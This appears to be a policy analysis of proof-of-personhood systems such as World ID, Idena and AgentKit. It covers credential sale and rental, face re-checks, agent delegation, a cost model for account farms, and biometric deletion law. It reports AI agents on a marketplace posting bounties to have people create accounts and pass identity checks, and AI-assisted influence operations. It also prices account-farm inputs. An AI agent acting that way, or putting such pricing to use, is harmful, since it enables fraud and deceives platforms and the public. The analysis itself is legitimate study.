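Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that each company had found mathematical flaws in part of the cryptography that internet security relies on. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards institute NIST, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies have brought forward their move to post-quantum cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so an issuer can't tell from the statement whether its system is at risk.

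Secret shares are the safest form of storage. One server's share of an iris code is consistent with every possible code, so a thief who has only that share can't recover the code, even with better mathematics. Crowdfund Insider describes World's multi-party system as quantum secure, which is fair for shares that stay on separate servers. But the Orb has to send the shares to those servers, and someone who recorded the traffic to two of them and later broke its encryption could reconstruct the iris code. Post-quantum encryption on those connections would guard against this, but only for people who enrol after the issuer introduces it.

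Only encryption protects the templates in a homomorphically encrypted database. BioZKFHE uses the BGV cipher, which relies on lattice problems, as do several of NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies' assurance about those standards is encouraging, but it doesn't cover BGV with an issuer's chosen settings. If the cipher were broken or the key exposed, a thief with an old copy of the database could read every template in it.

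Old nullifiers are at risk from quantum computers in some designs but not in others. A Semaphore nullifier is a hash of a long random secret, so there is no ciphertext to decrypt. World ID 4.0's nullifiers also depend on the OPRF servers' key, which a quantum computer could work out. An attacker with that key could try every registry number, as colluding servers could. Switching to a new key would protect only the nullifiers made with it. The old ones would still be in platforms' databases and on public blockchains, where the attacker could match them to registry numbers.

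## Selling, lending and delegating a verified account

Suppose an issuer has scanned Ana, found no earlier record of her and given her a credential that nobody can trace. She can still hand it to someone else. An operator with 10,000 agents doesn't need to fake any irises if 10,000 people will enrol and hand over their credentials. The third premise, that the enrolled person keeps control of the credential, therefore depends on what people do after enrolment.

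### Five ways to hand over a credential

| Arrangement | What happens to Ana's credential |
|---|---|
| Sale | She gives a buyer her key for a single payment and forgets about it. |
| Rental | She lets an operator use it for as long as the payments continue. |
| Coercion | A partner, employer or official makes her hand it over or use it as they direct. |
| False pretences | A recruiter pays her to "test an app" and keeps a key that she doesn't know exists. |
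| Delegation | She lets an AI agent use it for a task that she has chosen. |

In every case, the forum from the earlier example receives a valid proof and the nullifier 84, and it cannot tell from either one whether Ana agreed. A platform can look for other signs, such as hundreds of credentials used from one network address, but hundreds of honest customers of one agent company could produce the same pattern.

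*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) openly accepts this limit. A person's European digital identity wallet shows an issuer that it holds state-issued identity data, and the issuer blind-signs *k* tokens for the coming period. A website admits anyone who spends a token, and it can't tell a rented token from a delegated one. But the person can rent out at most *k* identities per issuer on any one site in that period, and each one they rent out leaves them one fewer to use themselves. If *k* is 1, a person who rents out their identity gives up their own place on the site.

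That is a sacrifice for someone who uses the site, but not for someone who never wanted an account there. The limit also works only if each person has just one pseudonym at the issuer. Today's wallets don't enforce this, because a user can delete a pseudonym and get another.

### What happened at Idena

Idena is a blockchain project that launched in August 2019 and promised each verified person one vote and one share of the rewards. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman traced who actually controlled the accounts in *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (2024). Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and he and Berman both hold its tokens, but the findings are unfavorable to the project.

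Idena used no biometrics. Every one to three weeks, all members logged in at the same moment and had two minutes to solve six picture puzzles. Because everyone took the test at once and had so little time, one person could usually keep up only one account, and rarely two or three. Bots didn't manage to pass during the period studied, which ended in May 2022.

The project also made accounts hard to sell. It locked 20 percent of each reward inside the account. Anyone with the key could withdraw that money, but doing so cancelled the identity. A seller who kept a copy of the key could take the buyer's payment and then empty the account, which made buying one risky.

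Operators instead began paying people to solve the puzzles, while keeping the keys and collecting the rewards themselves. Some gave participants modified software that hid the key from them. In December 2020, a Russian operator told the Idena team about a pool of more than 500 people who took the tests for payment in local currency. An Indonesian operator later turned out to have over 1,400 paid accounts. Pictures from an Egyptian pool showed children, and it is unclear whether they were paid or thought they were playing a game.

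An account earned roughly $2 to $14 per round for half an hour's work or less, while the median hourly wage was about $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia. An operator could pay the local wage and still make a profit.

In March 2021, Idena let members assign their accounts openly to a pool, whose operator could run the necessary server without their keys. Even so, Ohlhaver and colleagues found signs that an outsider held the keys in each of the 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. For example, many accounts acted at the same moment or sent their money to the same place. Transfers between pools showed that some had the same operator, which left 23 operators in total. By May 2022, these operators controlled at least 40 percent of all accounts and about 48 percent of the rewards, and three of them controlled 19 percent of the accounts.

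There is strong evidence that outsiders held the keys, but it is less clear how many participants understood the arrangement. The same transactions would appear if people had knowingly hired an operator to save themselves trouble. Ohlhaver and colleagues infer that most participants didn't understand, partly because they found no complaints from participants and no advertising for such a service. Two operators with about 14 percent of the accounts also admitted paying people to take the tests. However, the absence of complaints could equally mean that customers were satisfied. This uncertainty matters little for the third premise, because someone other than the enrolled person controlled the account either way.

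Repeated live checks did not prevent large-scale rental on Idena. Participants turned up every few weeks, passed the check, and let the operator control the account. The 40 percent figure isn't a forecast for other systems, because Idena paid people for having an account and most platforms don't.

### Markets for accounts and for people

World ID has also had a resale problem. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite 2023 press reports that sellers on Chinese social media and shopping sites offered verified accounts for World's app, using credentials from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. Another article mentioned a price of $30. These reports are allegations and don't establish how many accounts were sold. Ohlhaver and colleagues expect people to rent out accounts if World makes selling them harder, as happened at Idena.

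World used to attract members with cryptocurrency, which gave buyers a reason to collect accounts. According to The Defiant's *World Enters 'Phase 3,' Extends Proof of Human to AI Agents*, it is now winding down token rewards as a way to grow and turning to paid verification. That removes one reason to buy accounts, but the motive to buy them for fraud may grow, because a credential becomes more useful to a fraudster as more services accept it. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) lists Zoom, DocuSign and Tinder among the companies in World's new and expanded integrations.

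AI agents can now also advertise for human help. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) studied RentAHuman, a marketplace where agents can hire people, launched in February 2026. They collected 303 advertised tasks, or bounties, on 20 February. Of these, 99 were posted through channels meant for software: 52 through ordinary programming interfaces and 47 through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools.

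People can use those channels too, so agents may have written fewer than a third of the bounties. Some accounts did look automated. One posted 20 bounties with a median gap of 28 seconds, and another asked workers to submit results to a program on the poster's own computer. The count could also be too low, because software that operates a web browser looks like a human poster.

Eight bounties asked people to create accounts for others. One offered $12 to $15 for a Gmail account with a Google Voice number, had room for 100 workers and drew 87 applications. Another offered $150 for each verified account on a financial platform. Five more, all from software channels, typically paid people $3 to $5 to register with cryptocurrency and financial platforms through referral links and pass the identity checks.

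Porcelli says the study found a median price of $25 for tasks that include credential fraud. In the study itself, $25 is the median for all the bounties except two joke offers, and the median for account fraud is $13.

Few of the applications led to a recorded hire, and by Mehta and Deshkumar's counts, posters had filled less than 3 percent of the advertised places. The account-creation bounties they describe were for email, phone and financial accounts. The study is therefore evidence of demand for accounts with a person behind them, and of people willing to supply them, but not of a working trade in personhood credentials. The marketplace was still active on 31 May, when YeckehZaare found 980 listings there (*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, 2026).

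Marketplaces could refuse the most obvious offers. Seven simple screening rules, such as searching for phrases about account creation, flagged 52 of the 303 bounties with one false alarm. But Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after classifying the same bounties, and a poster who knows the rules can choose different words.

### Checking the holder's face again

A platform can ask for a fresh scan when someone uses a credential. WorldDAO calls these checks critical to preventing the sale and theft of World IDs, and lets each service choose between stronger assurance and less inconvenience.

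The check is easiest to run on the holder's phone. World concedes in its whitepaper, as Ohlhaver and colleagues quote it, that nobody can be sure such a phone runs the right code or that its camera input is genuine. This is a serious weakness because a seller can give the buyer a phone modified to report a match every time.

BioBind moves face capture to a separate certified device, and the phone proves that the face matches. Wang and colleagues call this capture-bound authentication.

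1. The service issues a challenge that it will accept only once.
2. The device scans the face, reduces it to a list of numbers and makes a commitment to the numbers and the challenge together. It then signs the commitment.
3. The phone proves in zero knowledge that these numbers are close enough to the template from enrolment.
4. A program on a blockchain checks the proof and marks the challenge as used.

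"Close enough" means that the squared distance between the two lists is within a set limit. If Ana's template were (3, 5, 2) and her new scan (4, 5, 1), the squared distance would be 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. For a buyer with the scan (7, 1, 4), it would be 16 + 16 + 4 = 36. With a limit of 4, Ana passes and the buyer fails. The buyer can't reuse Ana's old scan either, because the device signed it for a different challenge.

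In Wang and colleagues' test, the phone's share of the work took about 2.0 seconds on a computer, compared with 1.1 seconds if the device was trusted to do the matching itself. A challenge and its answer used about 430,000 gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation, or roughly 20 times as much as a simple payment. The larger expense would be a certified scanner for every user. Wang and colleagues simulated that scanner in software and haven't validated its liveness detection or its protection against tampering.

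World's drafts WIP-201 and WIP-202 require no special scanner. As Wang and colleagues describe them, the phone sends the face image to an enclave, a sealed area of a cloud server's processor. Software there compares the faces and signs the result, and a zero-knowledge proof ties that result to the credential and the challenge. Users must trust the enclave with their images, and services must trust the supplier of the matching software. With either design, the face check is much harder to fake than one run on the seller's own phone.

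Neither stops a seller who is willing to cooperate. When the forum asks for a scan, the operator can forward the request to Ana, who looks into the camera and sends back a genuine proof. The check makes an outright sale less useful, because the buyer needs her again for the next scan, but it also lets her charge for each one.

### Hardware keys, expiry and recovery

If a phone keeps the credential's key in a secure chip, Ana can't copy the key to a buyer. She can still sell the phone or let the buyer control it remotely. With World ID 4.0, she may be able to add the buyer's key to her account instead. An issuer could forbid extra keys, but then everyone who lost a phone would depend entirely on account recovery.

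Expiry limits how long a sold credential stays useful. In Porcelli's design, the issuer changes its signing key at the end of each period, so all the old tokens stop working. A shorter period gives buyers less for their money but makes honest users return to the issuer more often. The issuer also learns when each person collects new tokens, which can help it link people to their visits. Idena's members had to prove their personhood again every one to three weeks, but operators paid them each time.

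Some cryptographers have tried to make renting out an account risky for the account holder. Porcelli mentions tokens that reveal their owner after too many uses in one context, and others that let a buyer steal the seller's secret. The first kind would catch someone who oversells, but not someone who rents out exactly the permitted amount. The second kind would deter people who have something valuable attached to the secret, but someone who enrolled only for the money has little to lose. The second kind could also punish people for trusting the wrong AI agent with an honest task. Neither kind is part of an established standard.

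Recovery works differently, by letting the seller betray the buyer. If Ana can return to the issuer and replace the key, a buyer can't be sure that the credential will work tomorrow. This is a good defence against one-off sales, and it lets people who were tricked into handing over a key regain control of their credential. It is less effective against rental, since Ana has no reason to reclaim a credential while it brings in money, and against coercion, since the victim may not dare to reclaim theirs.

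Getting the key back doesn't undo what the buyer did with it. Ana's nullifier at the forum is still 84, so if the forum banned the buyer, the ban now applies to her. The buyer may also still be logged in with a password, and the forum must decide whether a fresh proof from Ana should override that login. Ohlhaver and colleagues point out that recovery can also be abused, because a thief with someone's iris data and a fake good enough to fool the Orb could have that person's World ID reissued.

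### Who decides what the account posts

A face check can show that someone resembling the enrolled person was in front of a camera at 10:05, but not who wrote the message at 10:06. The other measures show even less. A hardware key identifies the chip that signed, expiry shows that somebody renewed the credential recently, and recovery determines who can take it back.

Checking more often doesn't close this gap. Even if a forum demanded a scan before every message, Ana could still paste in text from an agent or an employer. ForkLog describes a stricter check that compares a person's image from the Orb with a live selfie and the current video frame. A match is useful evidence that the person on a video call is the one who enrolled, but that person could still be reading from a script.

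The checks are more valuable when the approval itself matters. According to ForkLog, the software company Vercel lets developers require human verification at any step of an agent's work. If an agent is about to send $5,000, the owner's approval just before the transfer may be what the bank needs, regardless of who drafted the payment.

### How AgentKit connects agents to people

Delegation can be open. In March 2026, World launched AgentKit, which lets people with a World ID vouch for their agents. Snow (2026), in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*, observes that a company founded to protect humans from bots was now helping bots "borrow a person's humanity". The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* reports that AgentKit works with x402, a system from Coinbase and Cloudflare that lets agents pay for online services.

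The search company Exa uses AgentKit to offer free trials. Exa's *World AgentKit* explains that an agent qualifies if it is in AgentBook, World's registry of agents with a verified person behind them. When such an agent requests a search, Exa sends back a price and a challenge, and the agent can either pay or answer the challenge. If it answers, Exa looks up the person's anonymous identifier, called humanId, and counts the search against their free allowance. Exa's *What is AgentKit?* confirms that two agents with the same person behind them share one allowance. If the allowance were 100 searches, Ana's ten agents would share 100, not get 1,000.

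An agent without a verified person behind it can still use the service by paying. Browserbase, which rents out web browsers for agents, also rewards proof of human backing without requiring it. A paying agent gets a standard browser, and one that also proves it has human backing gets a "verified" browser.

World has since extended AgentKit to users of popular agents such as Claude Code and Codex. According to Unchained, users connect their proof of personhood, generate an access key and link the agent. World also included agent verification in the tools for banks that Singal covered in October 2026. ForkLog reports that the login company Okta plans a product that would let services check whether an agent has a person behind it. *Verified Human Root* (Zagarella, 2026), an individual's draft and not an internet standard, proposes a common format for evidence that a chain of delegations began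 with a verified human.

A service that uses AgentKit this way learns that an agent is linked to an enrolled person, and which other agents on the service are linked to the same person. It doesn't learn the person's name, whether they read what the agent wrote, or whether they are working for somebody else. Shared allowances reduce privacy, since the service can tell that Ana's shopping agent and her medical research agent both belong to her. If humanId stays the same from one service to the next, services could follow one person's agents across the internet.

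### Counting people or excluding agents

The argument for counting people is that agents are useful and hard to keep out. If a restaurant site bans them, Ana can give her agent her password and let it book a table as her, so the ban hides agents from the site without stopping them. Open delegation lets the site see which visitors are agents and set one limit for all the agents that belong to the same person. A World spokesperson quoted by MEXC argues that a platform can let someone run several agents and still enforce limits per person. Counting people is the right approach for free trials, ticket sales and bookings, where the aim is to share something scarce.

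Forums have more reason to object to delegation. Suppose a forum has 10,000 members and allows each of them 20 messages a day, expecting most to write one or two. If every member delegates to an agent that uses the full allowance, the forum gets 200,000 messages a day without anyone breaking a rule. Readers may also think a "verified human" label means that a person wrote the message, when it means only that a person is answerable for the agent. Dating sites and public consultations depend on people contributing for themselves.

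Open delegation also makes renting easier, because Ana can register an operator's agents as her own instead of handing over her main key. This is safer for her, so more people may agree to it, and it again looks like an ordinary delegation to the platform.

Staff in an examination room can enforce a ban on agents because they can see who is typing, but an online ban mostly restrains people who are willing to obey it. Most services will therefore do better to admit declared agents and count the people behind them, with lower limits for agents where volume is a problem. A service that needs a person's own judgement has to supervise that person while they give it, because a credential can't provide that supervision.

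## How far a limit per person reduces account farms and agent swarms

A service that counts the people behind its agents still has to decide how much each person may do. The fourth premise is that platforms cap this, and simple arithmetic gives an idea of what a cap achieves. Suppose an operator holds the credentials of *k* people. The platform accepts one issuer, allows *c* accounts per person and lets each account send *r* messages a day, so the farm can send at most

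*k* × *c* × *r*

messages a day. Suppose also that the operator pays *p* to rent a credential until the platform bans its holder, which happens after *L* days on average. The operator then has to refill each of the *k* places every *L* days, so running the farm for *T* days costs about

*k* × *p* × *T*/*L*

The cost per message is *p*/(*c* × *r* × *L*). This leaves out what the operator pays for servers, staff and AI models, which it would need under any system of accounts.

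### The price of 10,000 accounts

Most platforms ask a new user for a code texted to a phone number. Vendors with banks of SIM cards sell these codes in bulk, and the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks their prices for more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. The index's *Methodology* page gives a higher typical price of around 50 cents per verification, but verification for the best-known social networks costs much less.

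Prices for verified people are fewer and less reliable. According to Gizmodo, the $30 reported for a World ID in 2023 was the lowest price. World said the sellers were trading World IDs, not iris scans. Mehta and Deshkumar's bounties for passing identity checks typically paid $3 to $5. On Idena, an operator paying Indonesia's median wage would have spent about $0.36 per round for half an hour of someone's time.

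| What the operator buys | Price each | Price of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Phone verification for Facebook's owner, Meta | $0.08 | $800 |
| Phone verification for X or Instagram | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| Phone verification for WhatsApp | $1.02 | $10,200 |
| Phone verification with a Japanese number | $4.93 | $49,300 |
| One Idena round at Indonesia's median wage | $0.36 | $3,600 |
| A person who passes an identity check (2026 offers) | $3–5 | $30,000–50,000 |
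| A World ID (2023 report) | $30 | $300,000 |

The operator with 10,000 agents can therefore get X accounts for all of them for about $1,000 today, but might pay $300,000 if X required a World ID. At that rate, $1,000 would cover World IDs from only 33 people.

Only the $30 is a price for a biometric credential, and it comes from a single press report from three years ago. Buyers may pay more now that more services accept World IDs, or less because a seller can reclaim a World ID with a second Orb scan, as The Block reported. Phone verifications can cost more than their list price. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, 21 percent of attempts worked with one large provider and over 90 percent with another. At the lower rate, a working account costs almost five times the list price if the operator has to pay for failures.

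The price of a verification depends as much on the country as on the platform. It averaged $0.26 in the United States and $0.08 in Russia, and the researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to SIM costs and photo ID rules. But a Facebook account registered in Russia can post about an American election, so an operator can buy phone numbers wherever they are cheap. Anonymous credentials have the same weakness. If a proof hides where its holder lives, an operator will recruit people in the poorest country that has an issuer.

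WhatsApp and Telegram show users' phone numbers, so a campaign there needs local ones. In the 30 days before national elections, prices rose by an average of 15 percent on WhatsApp and 12 percent on Telegram. An issuer could produce a similar effect by including the country of enrolment in the credential and letting platforms ask for it, though each holder would then be anonymous among fewer people.

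Stricter identity checks haven't ended the trade in accounts. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a Chinese-language shop selling TikTok accounts advertised as already real-name verified.

### Why the rate limit matters most

In the formula for the cost per message, doubling the price has the same effect as halving the rate limit or the time before a ban. The inputs differ in how much they can change. Replacing phone checks with a $30 credential raises the price 300-fold. An agent that posts every ten seconds sends 8,640 messages a day, and the limit of 20 a day on the forum in the earlier example would cut that by a factor of 432.

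| Price of a credential | Messages a day | Days before a ban | Cost of 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 (phone number) | 20 | 30 | $0.17 |
| $30 | 20 | 30 | $50 |
| $4 | 20 | 30 | $6.67 |
| $30 | 20 | 365 | $4.11 |
| $30 | 20 | 1 | $1,500 |
| $30 | 8,640 | 30 | $0.12 |

Spam can be cheaper on a platform that verifies every person but sets no rate limit (last row) than on one that checks only phone numbers and allows 20 messages a day (first row). Without a rate limit, the operator can run each account at machine speed and so needs far fewer of them. Such an account is easier to notice and might not last 30 days, but the cost would rise above $3 per 1,000 messages only if the account disappeared within a day.

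A rate limit and a limit per person work only together. Without a limit per person, if the forum allows 20 messages a day per account and accounts cost $0.10, an operator who wants to send 40 buys a second account. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) make this point more generally in *Scarcity Is Not Enough*: someone can get around limits on accounts by creating more accounts.

Whether $50 per 1,000 messages deters an operator depends on what the messages earn. The Cambridge index cites a 2022/2023 study in which €10 bought 10,000 likes (€0.001 each) or 200 comments (€0.05 each). If a like counts as one of the 20 daily actions, it would cost $0.05 at the rate in the second row of the table, about 50 times its old selling price. That would ruin the trade in likes. A comment would cost about as much to produce as it used to sell for, so that trade might survive at higher prices. A fraudulent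 application for student aid can bring in far more than $30, so the price of a credential is a weak deterrent there. These fraudsters are more likely to be limited by how many people's credentials they can get than by money.

### What a ban costs the operator

Replacing a banned phone-verified account costs another $0.10. After a ban on a person's stable nullifier, the operator has to find somebody new.

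With 10,000 places and a ban every 30 days, the operator needs about 120,000 people a year, which costs $3.6 million. The same farm with phone numbers costs $12,000 a year. The ratio is still 300 to 1, but vendors can keep adding phone numbers, whereas each person can be used only once per platform. Axios reported in April 2026 that about 17.9 million people had signed up for World ID, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America. In a year, the farm would use up 0.7 percent of everyone enrolled, or 11 percent of the North Americans if it recruited only there. Willing sellers would probably start asking for more than $30 long before that, but the model doesn't include this increase because *p* is fixed.

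All this depends on the platform catching the accounts. If each agent stays under the limit and writes plausible posts, the average account might last a year instead of a month, and the cost falls to a twelfth. The varied personas that Schroeder and colleagues describe might well last that long. Moderators may also hesitate to ban accounts permanently, because the penalty is severe for an honest member banned by mistake, and that hesitation gives the operator more time.

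### One person on a hundred platforms

The calculation so far assigns the whole $30 to one platform. But Anton Dek, who co-led the Cambridge study, points out that one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms, so a vendor recovers its cost from popular apps and profits from the rest. An operator can also reuse a rented credential, because no platform can tell that the person already has accounts elsewhere. If the operator uses each credential on 100 platforms, $300,000 pays for a million accounts at $0.30 each.

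*Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of saving using phone prices from 2013 and 2014, when a code for a single account cost $0.14 and a SIM card cost between $0.14 and $0.42. One card could verify at least five accounts, so a $0.14 card worked out to under $0.03 per account. An email address and a CAPTCHA added about half a cent per account. With that included, an estimate that assumed one code per account would have overstated the attacker's cost by a factor of 4.3 with $0.14 cards and 1.6 with $0.42 cards.

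They show that a cap on sharing removes the gap without raising the price for someone who wants one account. At the higher SIM price, a cap of three accounts per number was enough. They also note that enforcing a cap requires linking accounts to the resource behind them. A nullifier makes that link within one platform, so the limit per person works there. Enforcing a cap across platforms would mean recognising the same person on each one, which premise 5 rules out. An operator on many platforms will therefore always pay less per account than the price of a credential.

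### Costs that rise only in proportion

Even if a limit per person works perfectly, a farm's cost rises only in proportion to its number of accounts, because twice as many accounts need twice as many people. A state that can afford 10,000 people at $30 each can probably afford 100,000. Credentials lack the advantage that a good cipher gives its user, who can add one bit to the key and double the work of an attacker who tries every key, with almost no extra work of their own.

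A proportional cost is still better than what many systems achieve. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* defines *C*(*s*, *T*) as the least an attacker must spend to keep the influence of *s* participants for *T* periods. If the attacker can buy a resource once, divide it, move it between identities and reuse it, and if splitting it doesn't reduce its total influence, then *C*(*s*, *T*)/(*sT*) shrinks towards zero as *T* grows, because a one-time purchase of *a* per participant works out to only *a*/*T* per period. If every participant instead needs a resource that expires each period and can't be transferred, the attacker must pay at least a fixed amount per participant per period, so the total grows at least in proportion to *sT*.

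Maleki and colleagues put World ID in the second group, provided that nobody can resell or share the credential and automated agents can't generate it. The reported sales suggest that this condition doesn't hold. World ID also fits the first group better because a person enrols once and keeps the credential. *Beyond Identity Creation* (2026), by the same researchers, likewise counts personhood checks among the costs of creating an identity. A $30 credential kept for 30 months works out at $1 a month. Regular re-enrolment would make the cost recur, as would the repeated human challenges that *Human Challenge Oracle* (Maleki, Sainz and Legarda, 2026) proposes.

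*Beyond Identity Creation* proposes that each account complete a computation in every period to stay active, with no human participation required. The computation's steps can't run in parallel, and all accounts face the same deadline. An attacker whose processors are two to eight times as fast as an honest user's laptop would need 1,250 to 5,000 of them running at once to keep 10,000 accounts active. If accounts could prove activity with an ordinary signed message instead, one laptop core could keep about 80,000 accounts active in a two-second window.

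This improves how the cost grows, but the amount is tiny. Maleki and colleagues put it at less than a cent per identity per month, so the 10,000 agents would cost the operator under $100 a month. They present the scheme as an addition to sign-up checks, and it would add little against commercial farms. It would help more in peer-to-peer networks, where an attacker needs many identities at the same time.

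World says in a white paper, quoted in Biometric Update's *Are we human or are we agents*, that without proof of human, influence concentrates among those with bots, coordinated networks or purchased accounts. It argues that proof of human makes participation "human-bounded". That is true, but the bound is the number of people an operator can hire, and richer operators can hire more.

### Optional badges and compulsory checks

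The model assumes that every account has to be verified. If verification only adds a badge to an account, the operator can skip it and keep buying phone numbers to open more.

A badge is still informative, but less so when few honest people have one. Suppose a forum has 10,000 honest members and the operator adds 10,000 unverified agents. If 10 percent of honest members have a badge, the accounts without one belong to 9,000 people and 10,000 agents, so 53 percent are fake. Hiding posts from those accounts would silence most of the honest members. If 90 percent have a badge, 91 percent of the accounts without one are fake. The forum could then reasonably restrict those accounts, although this would also restrict 1,000 honest members.

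Compulsory verification closes this gap by shutting out everyone who can't or won't enrol. World's 17.9 million sign-ups are about one person in 460 worldwide, so a large platform that accepted only World ID would lose nearly all its users. To keep them, it would have to accept other issuers or easier checks. World ID has three levels of verification (a selfie, a government document or an Orb scan), and each company chooses which it requires. An operator will use the cheapest level the platform accepts, so adding a selfie option to an Orb requirement could reduce the price of a credential to the cost of defeating a phone's selfie check.

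Most of the announced deployments are optional or limited to particular uses:

- **April 2026.** Tinder was extending a Japanese pilot to the United States, where users can verify that a real person is behind a profile. DocuSign was testing World ID for signatures, and Zoom planned to use it on video calls. World also announced a tool for reserving concert tickets for verified people.
- **July 2026.** The World Foundation raised $52 million from a token sale to expand World ID across Zoom, Tinder and DocuSign, as Dina (2026) reported in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*.
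- **October 2026.** World ID for Zoom became available to all of Zoom's enterprise customers. Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, explains that verified participants get a blue badge and that companies decide which calls require it.

The early customers aren't entirely independent judges. Torpey (2026) points out in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* that Pantera Capital and the cryptocurrency arm of Bain Capital, both linked to the first group of Zoom partners, had bought World's token.

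No one has published a measurement of how much any of these deployments has reduced fake accounts, spam or fraud. Sign-up figures only count people who enrolled. Even good results from Zoom would be weak evidence about account farms, because fraud on a video call needs only one impostor. Tinder would be a better test, because the Cambridge researchers found that it was among the platforms with the largest stocks of fake accounts for sale. Tinder could require verification in some randomly chosen cities and compare total complaints there with those elsewhere. Comparing complaints about verified and unverified profiles wouldn't be enough, because swindlers may not apply for the badge.

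### Operations that need only a few accounts

In October 2026, OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts behind an Iranian influence campaign, which it described in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles on the conflict between the United States and Iran to online publications, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. One of the outlets had almost 2 million Facebook followers.

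Seven credentials at $30 each would have cost the operators $210, or nothing if seven staff members had used their own. According to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), the invented journalists had accounts on Facebook, Instagram and X, and one of their names had already come up in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. A ban attached to a person would have forced the operators to find another person for that Facebook account. It would not have helped the editors who received emails, because they needed to know whether the journalist existed under that name, which requires an identity check rather than proof of personhood.

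The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which a limit per person could have restricted. But those comments drew few likes, views or replies, so the limit would have removed the least successful part of the campaign.

The model fits a Russian campaign in the same report even less well. Its operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and recruited local people, who apparently did honest research without knowing who was behind it. Each of them could have truthfully passed any personhood check. Two years earlier, OpenAI's Ben Nimmo had told reporters that AI increases the volume of propaganda but doesn't solve the main problem of distribution (Michigan Public, 2024). Both campaigns got their distribution from institutions that readers might trust.

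Other operations do depend on having many accounts. The Cambridge researchers mention a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. Its accounts would cost $114 at $0.10 each, but $34,200 if each needed a verified person at $30, and replacing banned accounts would add to that. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several social networks. A limit per person would make each additional persona on a network more expensive for these operators, although they could use the same rented person on every network.

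A malicious swarm can fall on either side of this divide. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* distinguishes swarms from ordinary botnets and from human-led campaigns that use AI, such as the Iranian one. Its definition of a swarm sets no minimum size, and a limit on accounts per person doesn't make the agents worse at coordinating.

How many accounts a swarm needs depends on the size of the group that it wants to influence. If *N* honest people take part in a discussion, an operator who wants a share τ of the participants needs

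τ*N*/(1 − τ)

accounts, a formula that Maleki and colleagues use for votes. To make up a third of a discussion among 100 honest people, the operator needs 50 accounts. At $30 each that is $1,500, which a local pressure group could afford. Making up a third of a discussion among 10,000 honest people takes 5,000 accounts and $150,000.

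## Consent, deletion, exclusion and the non-biometric alternatives

The price of a swarm matters only if an issuer can tell 5,000 people from one person who enrols 5,000 times. A biometric issuer does this by keeping a record of everyone it has scanned. European law gives people a right to have such records erased, and anyone who uses that right can then enrol again as a new person.

### Erase the template and its owner can return

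Suppose the forum has banned Ana's nullifier, 84, and she asks the issuer to delete her template. If the issuer deletes it, her next scan matches nobody, so she gets a new credential with a new nullifier and the forum lets her in. If the issuer refuses, it keeps data about her eyes against her wishes for as long as the issuer exists.

According to a decision by Bavaria's data protection authority for private companies (BayLDA, 2025), World argued that relying on users' consent would "fatally defeat the purpose" of World ID. World offered a deletion option from 2 April to 8 May 2024, then dropped it when it split the stored iris codes among servers, because it didn't regard the pieces as personal data.

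BayLDA thought the conflict was much smaller. Someone who deletes and re-enrols normally still holds only one valid credential at a time, and there is no reason to treat everyone who asks for deletion as a banned user. It suggested that the issuer ask the connected platforms before each deletion whether they have blocked the person, and keep the template only if one has.

That is a sensible rule, but it is hard to build without weakening premise 5. The issuer doesn't know Ana's nullifiers, so it can't ask platforms about them. Her phone could prove in zero knowledge that none of them is on any platform's ban list, as users do in anonymous blocklist schemes. But the issuer would also have to check that the credential belongs to the eye whose template it is about to delete. Otherwise Ana could get her template deleted by borrowing the phone of a friend with no bans. To check this, the issuer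 would need a record linking the template to the credential, which a careful issuer doesn't keep.

A ban check also misses people who haven't been banned but want another account. Ana can join the forum, delete her template, enrol again and join a second time. She has only one valid credential, but her first forum account still works if the forum asked for proof only at sign-up. To prevent this, the forum would have to ask for proof again regularly and close accounts whose credentials have lapsed.

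A waiting period before deletion would slow repeat enrolment. If the issuer keeps each template for *D* months after a deletion request, one person can collect about *T*/*D* identities in *T* months. Over five years that is 60 identities with a one-month wait and five with a one-year wait. BayLDA considered temporary storage sufficient to stop people from repeatedly claiming the cryptocurrency that World paid for enrolling, but account farms have more to gain from re-enrolment. With a one-month wait, the farm that needed 120,000 people a year to replace its banned accounts would need only 10,000, if they all re-enrolled every month.

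### What the Bavarian order requires

World had its only EU establishment in Munich, so Bavaria's regulator, BayLDA, led the investigation for the whole EU. *First results of the “Worldcoin” investigation* (2024) announced the decision on 19 December.

World asked users for consent only for enrolment, when software computes the iris code and compares it with the database. To keep the code and compare it with the codes of people who signed up later, World relied on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that requires no consent. Users could therefore withdraw consent only between ticking the box and finishing the scan, which might be a few minutes or a few days. BayLDA held that storing biometric data to recognise people requires their explicit consent, and that World didn't have it.

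World replied that it identifies nobody and only sorts people into new and existing users. The regulator answered that real sorting, by eye colour for example, needs no stored records. World can tell that Ana is an existing user only by recognising her eye among millions of others. That seems right, and it would apply to any issuer that deduplicates by biometrics, however little else it knows about its members.

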